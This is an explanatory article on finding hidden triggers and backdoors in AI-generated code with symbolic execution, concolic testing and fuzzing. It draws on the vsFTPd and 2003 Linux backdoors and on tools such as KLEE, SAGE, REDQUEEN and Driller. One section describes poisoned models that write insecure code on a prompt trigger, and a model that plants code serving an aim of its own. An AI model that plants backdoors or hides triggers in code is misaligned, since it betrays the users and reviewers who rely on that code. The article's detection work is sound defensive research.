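# Symbolic execution, concolic testing and fuzzing for hidden triggers in AI-generated code

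## What is a hidden trigger in a program, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A hidden trigger is a condition on a program's input or surroundings that switches on behaviour its users don't know about. The input might be a secret password or an odd network packet, and the surroundings might be a date or the name of the machine. The program works as it should in all other cases, so it passes its tests. Two families of automated testing look for such conditions. Symbolic execution uses a solver to work out which inputs reach which parts of a program, and fuzzing runs the program on very many slightly altered inputs. Researchers developed both to find faults in human-written code, but they apply equally to code from a language model, which may have no author who can explain a strange line.

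In 2011, someone replaced version 2.3.4 of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server for Unix-like systems written by Chris Evans, with a doctored copy on the project's main download site. The copy stayed there for about three days (Leyden, 2011, *Popular FTP package download tarball poisoned*). On a server built from it, a user name containing ":)" opened a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reprints the function responsible, 23 lines of C that open network port 6200, wait for a connection, tie the program's input and output to it and start the standard Unix shell. Evans noted that there was no attempt at disguise and guessed that it was a prank.

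In Evans's account of the discovery, quoted in *vsftpd in the news* (Shnurapet, 2011), an alert came in and the file then failed a check of its digital signature. Testing plays no part in this account. It is less clear how far the copy spread. A contributor to Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, pointed the security researcher HD Moore to another copy on a mirror site. Moore thought its February date was forged, but the find still made him doubt that the exposure had lasted only one to three days, as he wrote in an exchange preserved in *Re: vsftpd download backdoored* (Evans, 2011).

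### Backdoors, logic bombs and deliberate bugs

In vsFTPd, the trigger is the condition that the user name contains ":)". The payload, the code that runs once the trigger holds, is the 23-line function. Together they make a code-level backdoor, which is a trigger and payload that someone writes into a program to give undue access or privilege to whoever knows the trigger.

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), add two more parts to this anatomy. The first is the input source, which supplies the triggering value. For vsFTPd this is a network connection, but it could also be the system clock. The second is the privileged state the attacker reaches, here the root shell. They also point out that a payload can be almost nonexistent. In one of their examples, a login routine admits a user if the password is valid or equals "\_BACKDOOR\_". The attacker reaches the same logged-in state as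 everyone else, without opening a shell or running a suspicious function.

A logic bomb is built the same way but usually does damage instead of granting access. The *logic bomb* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as intentionally inserted code that sets off a malicious function when specified conditions hold. Davis Lu, a developer at an Ohio company, wrote one that checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company directory. When the company put Lu on leave in September 2019, the check failed and the code locked out thousands of users, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025). Because the trigger depended on the account's status rather than on anything sent to the program, a test suite that ran while Lu was employed would have found a working login system.

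A backdoor can also be a deliberate bug that looks like a mistake. In November 2003, somebody broke into a server holding a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and added two lines to a function called wait4. They look like a routine check that rejects an invalid combination of options. But as Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains, the check contains "= 0" where a programmer would normally write "== 0". The double sign tests whether the current user is number zero, the all-powerful root user, while the single sign makes the current user root. Any program that called wait4 with that combination would have taken over the machine. No error message would have appeared, because the assignment yields zero, which C treats as false, so the line that reports the error never runs.

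Larry McVoy caught the change because it had no record of approval, but he overlooked the single equals sign. *Re: BK2CVS problem* (Ladd, 2003) quotes his reply in the thread, "Good eyes, I missed that."

In the Linux case, the circumstances of the break-in settle the question of intent, but often there is no such evidence. Thomas and Francillon hold that a planted exploitable bug, such as a buffer that overflows on a long input, is technically indistinguishable from an accidental one. A tester can show what a program does on some input, but finding out why the code is there takes a separate investigation.

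### The arithmetic of guessing

Most test suites pair inputs that a developer thought of with the results the developer expects. For a file server, those inputs include a correct password, a wrong password, an empty username and perhaps a very long one. A developer working from the file-transfer protocol's specification would have no reason to try a smiley.

Random inputs are the obvious remedy, and they work badly. Suppose the trigger compares four bytes of input with a fixed secret value. Four bytes can hold 2^32 different values, about 4.3 billion, and one of them is right. A tester guessing at random therefore needs 2^32 tries on average. At 10,000 runs a second the wait is:

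- for a 4-byte constant, 2^32 / 10,000 ≈ 429,500 seconds, or about five days;
- for an 8-byte constant, 2^64 / 10,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 seconds, or about 58 million years.

Trying the values in order instead of at random halves the average time, but the 8-byte search is still far too long. A thousand machines would cut the 4-byte search to about seven minutes, while the 8-byte search would still take 58,000 years. Real tests get much less computing time. Kokkonis and colleagues report that open-source projects typically allow about ten minutes when they automatically fuzz each new code change. In ten minutes, one machine can make six million tries, which gives it roughly one chance in 700 of hitting a 4-byte constant.

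By this measure the vsFTPd trigger was weak. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so a tester who already knew to vary a two-character user name would find it in under seven seconds on average. Most of the difficulty comes from the text that must surround those two bytes. The server looks at a user name only after it has recognised a login command, and a tester who had to produce the seven bytes "USER :)" from scratch, in exactly that spelling, would need about 230,000 years. This is why testers start from valid inputs and alter them.

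All these figures assume that the tester learns nothing from a wrong guess, which is true if the tester sees only the program's output. A tester who can look inside the running program learns much more, and the tools below rely on this.

### A trigger in the prompt is not a trigger in the program

With code from a language model, the word "trigger" has two meanings that are easy to mix up.

Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it writes sound code for most requests, but writes code with a security hole whenever the request mentions a certain company. That mention is a *prompt trigger*, which affects the model while it is writing the code. The finished program may contain no trigger. For instance, it may paste every visitor's input straight into a database command on every run, so an ordinary security test has a fair chance of finding the hole.

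Suppose a model writes a login page that accepts any password when the user name is "qz81". That condition is a trigger in the sense used so far. It is part of the finished program, so it works the same way regardless of who asked for the page or how they worded the request.

The two kinds of trigger can occur together, when a cue in the prompt leads the model to write a program with its own secret condition. Testing the program can reveal only the condition in the program, because the prompt is not one of the program's inputs. Finding prompt triggers requires testing the model, with different methods.

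A trigger can get into generated code in several ways. The model may make a mistake, such as leaving in a test login; Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers attribute many of their own backdoors to leftover debug code. Someone may have poisoned the model by adding doctored examples to its training data. A model might pursue an aim of its own and plant code that serves it. An attacker may hide instructions in a project's files, which a coding agent then reads and follows. Or the model may write good code that relies on a tampered dependency, the way the backdoor in the compression library xz reached the remote-login software OpenSSH in 2024. How the trigger got there makes little difference to a tester, because the comparison with a secret value looks the same in the code.

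### The tools in plain words

A *branch* is a point where a program goes one way or another depending on a condition, such as whether the user name contains ":)". A *path* is the sequence of these decisions from start to end. Every run of the program follows one path. A hidden payload is code that lies only on paths that normal runs never take.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values, so the user name is not "alice" but a symbol that could stand for any name. At each branch, the engine follows both sides and records what must be true of the name on each. The requirements collected along one path form a formula called its path condition. The engine passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula over numbers, bits, arrays or strings, or shows that there are none. For the doctored vsFTPd, one of the formulas would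 include "the name contains a colon followed by a closing bracket", and the solver would supply such a name. Because the solver doesn't guess, finding an 8-byte constant in a plain comparison takes hardly more work than finding a 2-byte one. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) uses the search for a login backdoor as its opening example of why symbolic execution is useful.

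Each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches in a row give more than a billion. This growth is called path explosion, and loops make it worse. Concolic execution (the word joins "concrete" and "symbolic") partly avoids this problem by following one path at a time. The tester runs the program on a real input, such as the name "alice", while the engine records the path condition for that run, including the fact that "alice" does not contain ":)". The engine then reverses that one requirement, uses the solver to find a name that satisfies the new condition, and runs the program again with that name. It still has to choose which of the many recorded branches to reverse next.

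A fuzzer mutates some starting inputs at random and runs the program on the results, without using a solver. If the program is quick, the fuzzer can do this thousands of times a second. Modern fuzzers also track coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have reached, and keep any input that reaches something new for further mutation. A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so a person (or increasingly a tool) has to supply a harness, a small program that converts those bytes into the form the code expects and passes them in. The harness for an image library, for example, loads each string of bytes as if it were a picture file. If the harness never calls the function that contains the trigger, the fuzzer can run for a year without reaching it.

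Testing also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the program's behaviour on an input is acceptable. A fuzzer's usual rule is that the program must not crash or misuse memory.

### Reaching, recognising, and what is left over

A tester looking for hidden behaviour has to find an input that reaches the hidden code, recognise that the resulting behaviour is wrong, and know how much of the program the search did not cover. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

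vsFTPd separates the first two neatly. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, ran an off-the-shelf fuzzer on the backdoored server ten times. Every run found an input that set off the backdoor, after 5 minutes and 41 seconds on average. With its usual oracle the fuzzer would have reported nothing, because opening a shell is not a crash. It would have filed the input away as an interesting one and carried on. ROSA caught the backdoor because its makers had replaced the oracle with one that compares the requests a program makes to the operating system. A well-made backdoor does not crash, so reaching the code is wasted effort for any tester who watches only for crashes.

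Coverage is the natural measure for the third problem, but it can mislead in both directions. Low coverage is common. When Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed 337 code changes from 12 open-source projects, the runs reached about 32% of the lines on average, mostly because the harnesses at the time did not lead to the rest. Longer runs help only modestly. In an experiment by Liyanage and colleagues, cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), coverage grew logarithmically over long runs, so each doubling of the running time added roughly the same small amount.

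Tests can achieve high coverage and still miss a hidden trigger. In the "\_BACKDOOR\_" example, one successful login and one failed login execute every line of the check and take the decision both ways, without anyone typing the secret word. Similarly, every call to wait4 evaluates the backdoor condition in the 2003 Linux code, so a line-by-line report would mark it as tested. Only a report that tracks each part of a compound condition separately would show that part of the condition had never been true.

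A successful search produces an input that anyone can feed to the program to see the hidden behaviour. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. If a solver shows that a path condition has no solution, and the engine has modelled the program correctly, then no input follows that path and it can be ruled out. In theory an engine could do this for every path, but Baldoni and colleagues consider that unlikely to work beyond small applications. In practice, engines stop early and leave paths unexamined. Fuzzing can't rule out even a single path in this way. If a night of fuzzing finds nothing, that barely lowers the probability that the program contains an 8-byte trigger the fuzzer could only guess at.

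## How does a solver find the input that opens a hidden branch?

A program that runs its payload only on a trigger has to contain a check for that trigger. Symbolic execution turns the check into a formula, and a solver works out an input that satisfies it. This C function is small enough to follow by hand:

```c
void f(uint32_t x, uint32_t y) {
    if ((x ^ 0x5A5A5A5A) == 0x12345678)
        if (3*y + 7 == 100)
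            payload();
}
```

The inputs x and y are unsigned 32-bit numbers. Values that start with 0x are hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits. The ^ sign is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Because of the XOR, the required value of x appears nowhere in the program. Someone who searched the file for suspicious constants would find 0x5A5A5A5A and 0x12345678, and neither works as a password.

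### Running the program on unknowns

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, set out the basic procedure, and engines still follow it. The engine maintains a *symbolic state*, which holds the current position in the program, a formula for the value of each variable, and the path condition. It then works like this:

1. Each input gets a symbol instead of a value. The path condition starts as "true", because the engine has assumed nothing yet.
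2. At ordinary statements, the engine computes with formulas. If y holds the symbol β, then after the statement z = 3*y + 7 the variable z holds 3β + 7.
3. At a branch with condition q, the engine sends the solver two queries. If π is the path condition so far, they are π ∧ q and π ∧ ¬q, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
4. If only one query has a solution, every input on this path goes the same way, and the engine goes that way too. If both have solutions, the engine forks. It copies the state, adds q to one copy's path condition and ¬q to the other's, and continues with each copy separately.
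5. When a path ends, the solver supplies actual values that satisfy its path condition. These make up a concrete test.

A formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of values makes it true, and *unsatisfiable* if no choice does.

In the function f, the engine forks at both checks and ends up with three paths. If α and β are the symbols for x and y, and ⊕ stands for XOR, the path to the payload has the condition

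(α ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A = 0x12345678) ∧ (3β + 7 = 100).

King showed that, in the ideal version of this procedure, every finished path has at least one real input that follows it, and no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. The three conditions for f therefore divide all 2^64 possible pairs into separate groups. One pair reaches the payload, 2^32 − 1 pairs pass the first check but fail the second, and the rest fail the first check.

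An analyst also learns more from a path condition than from a single test, because the condition describes every input that follows the path. For the doctored vsFTPd, one formula would cover all the user names with a smiley at a given position.

The two checks in f could also be one condition joined by "and". Compilers usually split such a condition into separate branches, so an engine that works on the compiled code forks at each part. For the wait4 backdoor of 2003, an engine able to run the function would have a separate path on which the first half of the condition holds and the assignment runs.

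### Running it on real values and reversing one branch

Concolic execution builds the same formulas while the program runs normally on an actual input. Suppose that a run meets n branches that depend on the input, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be their conditions as they turned out on that run. If the first branch compared x with 5 and x was 8, for example, c₁ is "x ≠ 5". The path condition of the run is c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ. To make the program turn the other way at branch k, the engine sends the solver the query

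c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬cₖ.

The first k − 1 conditions keep the program on its old route as far as branch k, and the last one makes it take the other direction there. The engine drops the conditions after branch k because the new route may contain different branches. If the solver finds a solution, the engine runs the program on it, records a new list of conditions, and repeats the process.

Here is the whole search for f, starting from x = y = 0:

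| Run | Input | Conditions on this run | Next query | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | x ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A ≠ 0x12345678 | x ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A = 0x12345678 | x = 0x486E0C22 |
| 2 | x = 0x486E0C22, y = 0 | x ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A = 0x12345678 and 3y + 7 ≠ 100 | x ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A = 0x12345678 and 3y + 7 = 100 | x = 0x486E0C22, y = 31 |
| 3 | x = 0x486E0C22, y = 31 | both equations hold | none | the payload runs |

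On the first run, the program exits before it reads y, so the first query has no condition on y, and y keeps its value of 0. On the second run, 3y + 7 equals 7, so the program fails the second check, which gives the engine a condition on y to negate.

A person would solve both equations with algebra. XOR undoes itself, so x = 0x12345678 ⊕ 0x5A5A5A5A = 0x486E0C22, and 3y = 93 gives y = 31. Solvers for machine arithmetic often work on single bits instead. *EXE* (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2006) describes a solver called STP that simplifies a formula with mathematical identities, translates it into a formula whose variables are all true or false, and passes that to an off-the-shelf solver for such formulas. In this form, the XOR equation is 32 separate one-bit equations. The multiplication is a column addition, because 3y = y + 2y. The lowest bit of 93 fixes the lowest bit of y, which determines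 what goes into the next column, and so on to the highest bit.

Because the solver works with bits, it also accounts for solutions that school algebra can miss. Results in 32-bit arithmetic wrap around at 2^32, so the equation 2y + 6 = 100 has two solutions, 47 and 47 + 2^31. In f the multiplier is odd, so 31 is the only solution.

A random pair opens the payload with probability 2^-64, the same odds as guessing an 8-byte constant. The concolic search needed three runs and two queries. It could solve the comparisons one at a time because the condition for passing the first check stayed in the formula while the solver worked on the second.

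### From a debugger at IBM to the Windows test labs

King's system, EFFIGY, was an interactive debugger. When both sides of a branch were possible, the user typed "go true" or "go false", and could save the state and come back to try the other side. Another command explored the paths automatically, up to a limit on the number of statements. For a binary search through an array of five elements, it produced eleven paths, each with its condition and result. EFFIGY handled only integers and arrays of integers, in a small language modelled on PL/I.

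In 2005, *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen) combined symbolic execution with random testing to produce the loop of running, recording and reversing. *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) credits Larson and Austin with first mixing concrete and symbolic runs. They ran a program on a given input, then used the recorded constraints to look for other inputs that would cause an error along the same path. DART instead used the constraints to reach new paths. It also generated its own test harness by reading the source code to find a function's inputs and then generating random values of the right types.

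DART's most useful idea for hidden triggers is to let a real run get past conditions that its solver can't handle. The solver could handle only linear arithmetic. Godefroid and colleagues give the example of a function that first tests whether x·x·x > 0 and then crashes if x is positive and y is 10. A purely symbolic tool of the time would have stopped at the cube. DART picks a random x, which is positive about half the time, and when it is, the run passes the first test without the solver. The engine records no constraint for that branch, so the solver only has to supply y = 10. Difficult arithmetic in front of a trigger therefore doesn't protect it if ordinary inputs often get through the arithmetic.

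CUTE introduced the word "concolic" and extended the loop to inputs that contain pointers. In an example from Sen and colleagues, a function fails only if its input x is positive and the first cell of its linked list holds 2x + 1 and points back to itself. CUTE began with an empty list and x = 236. On the second run it added a cell holding 634, on the third it chose x = 1 and a cell holding 3, and on the fourth it connected the cell to itself and hit the error. The same loop can therefore find triggers that depend on the shape of a data structure, as well as those that depend on a number or a word.

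EXE went back to forking, but with constraints that were exact to the bit. Low-level C code often treats the same memory as a number in one line and as part of a network packet in the next, and EXE could track it through such changes. Before each risky operation, such as a division or an array access, EXE also used the solver to check whether any input on the current path could make the operation fail. Cadar and colleagues admit that they puzzled over their own 24-line demonstration program, gave up, and used EXE to check their reasoning. EXE also found bugs in the BSD and Linux packet filters, a network configuration server, a regular expression library and three Linux file systems, and produced inputs that triggered them.

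In 2008, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented a complete redesign of EXE in *KLEE* and tested it on a much larger scale. KLEE runs programs in the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It keeps all its symbolic states in one process so that they can share memory, which is necessary because even a small program can have many states open at once. The Unix tool hostid had 95,982 with memory capped at one gigabyte. Since solving took up most of the running time, KLEE also avoids queries where it can, for instance by reusing earlier answers and leaving out irrelevant constraints.

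KLEE's main test was on GNU Coreutils, a set of 89 basic Unix commands such as ls and sort. Its generated tests covered over 90% of the lines in each tool on average. A run of about 89 hours beat the line coverage of the developers' own test suite, built over fifteen years, by 16.8%. It also found ten fatal errors, three of which were more than 15 years old. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs.

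SAGE, a concolic tool built at Microsoft, works on x86 machine code. In *SAGE*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar describe the advantage as "what you fuzz is what you ship". This is useful against backdoors because an attacker who interferes with the build can put a payload into the shipped file without leaving it in the source.

SAGE also contributed a way to get more new inputs from each recording. A single run of Excel on a 45,000-byte file executes nearly a billion instructions, which makes the symbolic part very slow. SAGE therefore reverses every recorded branch in turn, while a plain depth-first search would reverse only one. Suppose a program fails only on "bad!" and the first input is "good". The recording has four conditions, one per character, and reversing each one separately gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". SAGE then ranks the new inputs by how much new code they reach and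 records a run on the best one. After three more rounds, the search can reach "bad!".

The best-documented case is a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursor files. An outside researcher had reported it to Microsoft in December 2006, and Microsoft's extensive random fuzzing had missed it. SAGE started from an arbitrary valid cursor file and had no description of the format. Its first run recorded 341 branch conditions. After 7,706 tests, which took 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core, SAGE produced a file that crashed the program.

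SAGE also found about a third of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7. It usually ran last, so the other tools had already missed these bugs. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that SAGE ran for more than 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012, across hundreds of Windows applications.

KLEE and SAGE mostly reported crashes and memory errors. Their results are good evidence that a solver can reach code that years of testing had missed, but we can't infer from them how many silent payloads either tool would have reported.

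### Engines in use in 2026

KLEE is still a common starting point for research. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) built their engine on it in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*. But KLEE lags behind current compilers. The release notes for version 3.1 (KLEE, 2024) still recommended LLVM 13. Version 3.2 is packaged for FreeBSD and Nix, and Jones notes in a comment in the Nix packaging code that KLEE doesn't yet support LLVM 18. A tester whose project needs a recent compiler may first have to get the project to build with an old one.

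Testers have more tools to choose from for compiled programs. angr is an open-source toolkit that testers script in Python, and BINSEC (2026) can start its analysis from a core dump, a snapshot of a running program's memory. S2E runs a whole operating system in a virtual machine and explores a program inside it. S2E's *Latest Releases* lists the systems it can host. For Java, the University of Illinois offers jCUTE, a descendant of CUTE.

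Python is a harder case because its variables have no declared types, while every symbol in a solver must have one, and because its lists can change length at any time. *Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lack of a widely adopted Python engine to these features and says most existing engines handle only simple types such as integers and floats.

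| Language | Engine | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C, through LLVM | KLEE 3.2 | FreeBSD's package builds with LLVM 13 to 16 |
| Binaries | angr | eight or more processor architectures |
| Binaries | BINSEC 0.11 | 32- and 64-bit x86, ARM and RISC-V, and 64-bit PowerPC |
| Binaries | S2E | whole guest systems; Linux 6.8.2 since April 2024 |
| Java | jCUTE | concolic testing, including programs with several threads |
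| Java and Android | angr | experimental |
| Python | LLM-Sym, a research prototype by Wang and colleagues | integers, floats and lists; a language model translates path conditions for the solver |
| Rust | a binary engine, or KLEE | the compiled program works with a binary engine; KLEE needs a Rust compiler old enough to produce LLVM code it can read |

### What a result proves

The third run of f reached the payload, so the pair x = 0x486E0C22, y = 31 is a *witness*, an input shown to set off the payload. The solver's answer was only a prediction until that run confirmed it. According to Cadar and colleagues, EXE's predictions hold only if the engine has collected all the constraints on the path, the solver produces a solution to them, and the program behaves the same way each time. A program that reads the clock or depends on the timing of its threads can break the last condition.

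KLEE has produced false alarms, some because of such programs and some because of bugs in KLEE or in its models of the system. Running the test on an ordinary copy of the program exposes these false alarms. Because a witness can be checked this way, its validity doesn't depend on the quality of the engine. Godefroid and colleagues point out that an error found by DART is real even if the theory behind the solver is incomplete or wrong. Bouras and Mechtaev rely on this when they let a language model write helper code for the solver, and they check every resulting input against the original program.

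An unsatisfiable query shows only that no input can follow a particular path, or the beginning of one, in the engine's model of the program, and that model may be wrong. King's ideal version of symbolic execution used whole numbers of any size and ignored overflow. Suppose a payload runs only if x + 1 < x. No whole number satisfies this check, so an engine built on whole numbers would report that the payload is unreachable. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, however, x = 4,294,967,295 satisfies it, because adding 1 wraps the value round to zero.

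The engine's model can also have gaps outside the program. When code calls a library or reads from the network, the engine often needs a stand-in for that library or network. People frequently have to write these stand-ins by hand, as Li, Meng and Duck (2025) note in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*. If a stand-in for the clock returns only dates in 2026, the engine treats a trigger set for 2030 as unsatisfiable.

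Even with a perfect model, an unsatisfiable query rules out only one path, and the same payload may be reachable through a different series of branches. Sometimes the solver stops without an answer, which doesn't show that no such input exists. King's approach was to explore both sides of an undecided branch. This can waste time on paths that no real run could follow, but it doesn't lose a trigger, whereas an engine that drops the branch to save time might.

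To rule out a payload, the engine has to check every path, which it can do for small programs. One of DART's examples crashes only if x = y and y = x + 10, which is impossible. DART's first run had x and y different, its second had them equal, and the remaining query had no solution, so DART stopped, having proved that no input causes the crash. Godefroid and colleagues state the general rule as a theorem with three cases. If DART reports a bug, some input causes it. If DART stops without reporting a bug, no input causes one, and it has exercised every path. Otherwise it runs forever. The second case requires that DART could handle every formula it met. When it can't handle one, it substitutes a concrete value, sets a flag, and doesn't claim completeness.

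A complete search of f can also prove that it has only one password. After finding the first pair, a tester can add the condition "and not this pair" to the payload's path condition and query the solver again. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which rules out any other pair on that path, and the other two of f's three paths avoid the payload.

Most programs loop or keep accepting new messages, so the tester has to limit how far to explore them. In DART's air-conditioning example, the program receives numbered messages, such as "the room is hot" or "the door is closed", and should never leave the cooling off when the room is hot and the door is shut. With a limit of one message, DART explored every path in six runs and correctly found no fault. With a limit of two messages, it found a fault on the seventh run, because the cooling stays off if the door closes first and the room heats up afterwards.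 A backdoor that waits for two packets in the right order would also pass the one-message test.

Raising the bound sharply increases the number of runs needed. Godefroid and colleagues also ran DART on a 400-line implementation of a login protocol with a known weakness. In one version of this test, DART covered one message in 5 runs, two messages in 85 and three in 6,260, without finding an error. The attack needed four messages, and DART found it after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes.

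The bounds of a search are often easy to overlook because they are set in the command that starts it. When Cadar and colleagues demonstrated KLEE on the Unix tool tr, they allowed up to three arguments, one of a single character and the others of ten, plus 2,000 bytes in each input file. They also set a two-minute time limit, within which KLEE produced 37 tests that covered every executable statement. Even if KLEE had also followed every path within those limits, it would have missed a trigger that needed an eleven-character argument.

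King already described a way to get past the bounds. If someone supplies a statement that stays true on every round of a loop, the engine can check that one round preserves it and then reason about any number of rounds at once. Li and colleagues note that tools can find such statements automatically for simple loops, but that the general problem is either computationally very hard or undecidable.

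## When can a fuzzer find the trigger without a solver?

The concolic search found the trigger in the function f in three runs, by solving (x ^ 0x5A5A5A5A) == 0x12345678 and then 3*y + 7 == 100. A fuzzer can also find it, in about five days. A feature available since 2016 cuts that to about a second by changing how the fuzzer handles comparisons.

### The fuzzing loop

Many current fuzzers follow the design of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by Michał Zalewski. Its successor AFL++, which a community of volunteers maintains, runs the same loop:

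1. Take an input from a queue. At the start, the queue holds only the examples the tester supplied, known as seeds.
2. Mutate the input, for example by flipping a bit, overwriting some bytes at random, or joining it to part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run reached something new, add the mutated input to the queue. Otherwise throw it away. Then start again.

AFL++ detects "something new" by inserting a little code into the program while compiling it. As Kokkonis and colleagues explain, this code keeps a map with one byte for each jump between two blocks of the program, and adds one to that byte whenever a run makes the jump. If the tester has no source code, AFL++ can run the program in an emulator and keep the same kind of map, but more slowly.

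AFL also records roughly how many times each loop repeats during a run, in bands that start at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These counts can help a fuzzer easily solve a problem that is hopeless for a symbolic engine. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that reads 100 characters and continues only if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. A symbolic engine that forks at every character can reach 2^100 states. AFL keeps an input when its count of Bs reaches a new band, mutates it to get more, and soon has 25.

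A check such as x == 0x0123ABCD offers no such help. An input with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as an input with none right, so AFL detects no new coverage and discards the input. Each try therefore has the same 1 in 2^32 chance of passing as a random guess.

### Splitting the comparison

In August 2016 a developer known as laf-intel announced a remedy on AFL's mailing list, under the title *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*. The fuzzer stays as it is, and the compiler rewrites the program. In the copy that the tester fuzzes, one wide comparison becomes a chain of narrow ones:

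```c
if ((x >> 24) == 0x01)
    if (((x >> 16) & 0xFF) == 0x23)
        if (((x >> 8) & 0xFF) == 0xAB)
            if ((x & 0xFF) == 0xCD)
                payload();
```

The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now leads to a new branch, so AFL keeps the input and works on the next byte. If the positions of the four bytes are known, each takes 256 random tries on average. The total is 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, compared with about 4.3 billion for the unsplit check. An 8-byte constant takes 2,048 tries, or about a fifth of a second at 10,000 runs a second.

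Usually the fuzzer isn't told where in the file the trigger bytes belong. If it changes one random byte per run in a 1,000-byte file, only one run in a thousand changes the right byte, and the 4-byte search takes about a million runs. That still takes under two minutes, well within the ten minutes that open-source projects typically allow for fuzzing a code change.

Splitting also works on f, because XOR treats each byte separately. Starting from x = y = 0, the fuzzer must correct four bytes of x and then one byte of y, since 31 fits in one byte. Each correction takes 256 tries at the right byte, and the fuzzer has a one-in-eight chance of picking that byte, so the total is about 10,000 runs.

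According to AFL's *laf-intel instrumentation*, the compiler can treat switch statements and standard string-comparison functions in a similar way. AFL++ leaves all of this off by default, so a tester who doesn't set the right options gets the five-day search. The compiler also has to recognise the comparison. In 2019, laf-intel's code split the C functions strcmp and memcmp but not the similar function strncmp, which made it less effective on ar, a standard Unix archive tool. The current list includes strncmp.

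A more serious weakness is that splitting works only if the fuzzer can correct one byte without disturbing the others. Suppose the program multiplies two input fields and compares the product with a constant. A mutation that corrects the second byte of the product will often make the first byte wrong again, so the search becomes more like guessing.

### Copying the constant into the input

Programs often compare bytes that come straight from the input, with little or no processing. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) uses this by recording both sides of every comparison during one run of each new input. If one side appears in the input, the tool replaces it with the other side.

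In the REDQUEEN paper's example, the program checks whether its input starts with "MAGICHDR". Given "TestSeedInput", REDQUEEN detects that the program compares "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR", so it tries "MAGICHDRInput" and passes the check. It also tries values one higher and one lower, because the comparison could be testing for equality or for order. This takes a handful of runs, however long the constant is.

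Sometimes the compared value appears in too many places in the input. A small disk image is mostly zeros, so a comparison with zero could involve any of 60,000 positions. REDQUEEN first replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones without changing the path the program follows. After that, the compared value usually appears in only a few places. The program may also have converted the value, for instance by reversing the byte order or turning typed digits into a number, so REDQUEEN tries a short list of such conversions.

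Monitoring a run closely can make it at least 50 times slower, but REDQUEEN does this only once for each input in the queue. Aschermann and colleagues compared REDQUEEN's technique with the fuzzer's ordinary mutations on eight programs from GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled code. REDQUEEN's technique produced the most new inputs per minute on six of them.

The same trick gets past many checksums. A checksum is a field that must equal a sum over the rest of the file, so one side of the comparison comes straight from the input, and REDQUEEN can copy the computed sum into it. But the next mutation changes the sum again, so REDQUEEN patches the program to make the check always succeed, then fuzzes the code behind it. When it finds an interesting input, it repairs the checksum and confirms the result on the unpatched program. On a PNG image library, REDQUEEN reached as much code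 with the checksums in place as it did after the researchers removed them by hand. The fuzzer it is built on, run by itself, made almost no progress with the checksums in place.

REDQUEEN can solve an arithmetic check such as z == x*y + 17 if z is a raw input field, because it can copy the computed value into z. But if the program checks x*y against a constant, the product normally appears nowhere in the input, so REDQUEEN has nothing to replace. The XOR in f defeats it for the same reason, unless the compiler has simplified the check to x == 0x486E0C22. Compressed data is another obstacle, because the program compares bytes that look nothing like the ones in the file. Aschermann and colleagues expect compression to be hard for concolic engines too.

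### Calling a solver when mutation stalls

Hybrid fuzzing keeps the fuzzer's loop and adds a concolic engine for the branches that mutation can't pass. Driller (2016) runs AFL until a set number of mutations has produced nothing new. It then gives angr the inputs that had earlier reached something new. angr traces each one and solves for new inputs that take the other side of a branch, but only where that side leads to a jump that no input has made yet. Driller adds these new inputs to AFL's queue.

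Stephens and colleagues illustrate this division of work by adding a second check, a comparison with the 4-byte constant 0x42d614f8, to the program that counts Bs. AFL finds an input with 25 Bs. angr then follows that input and uses its solver to find the constant, so it doesn't have to explore the 2^100 states.

Driller was tested on 126 programs from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government competition in automatic bug-finding. The fuzzer, AFL, had four processor cores per program for up to 24 hours, and the symbolic execution engine, angr, had another 64 cores shared across all the programs. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and angr could produce useful inputs for only 13 of those. In those 13 programs, AFL found 28% of all the jumps that the experiment found before it got stuck. Inputs from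 angr added 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating those inputs.

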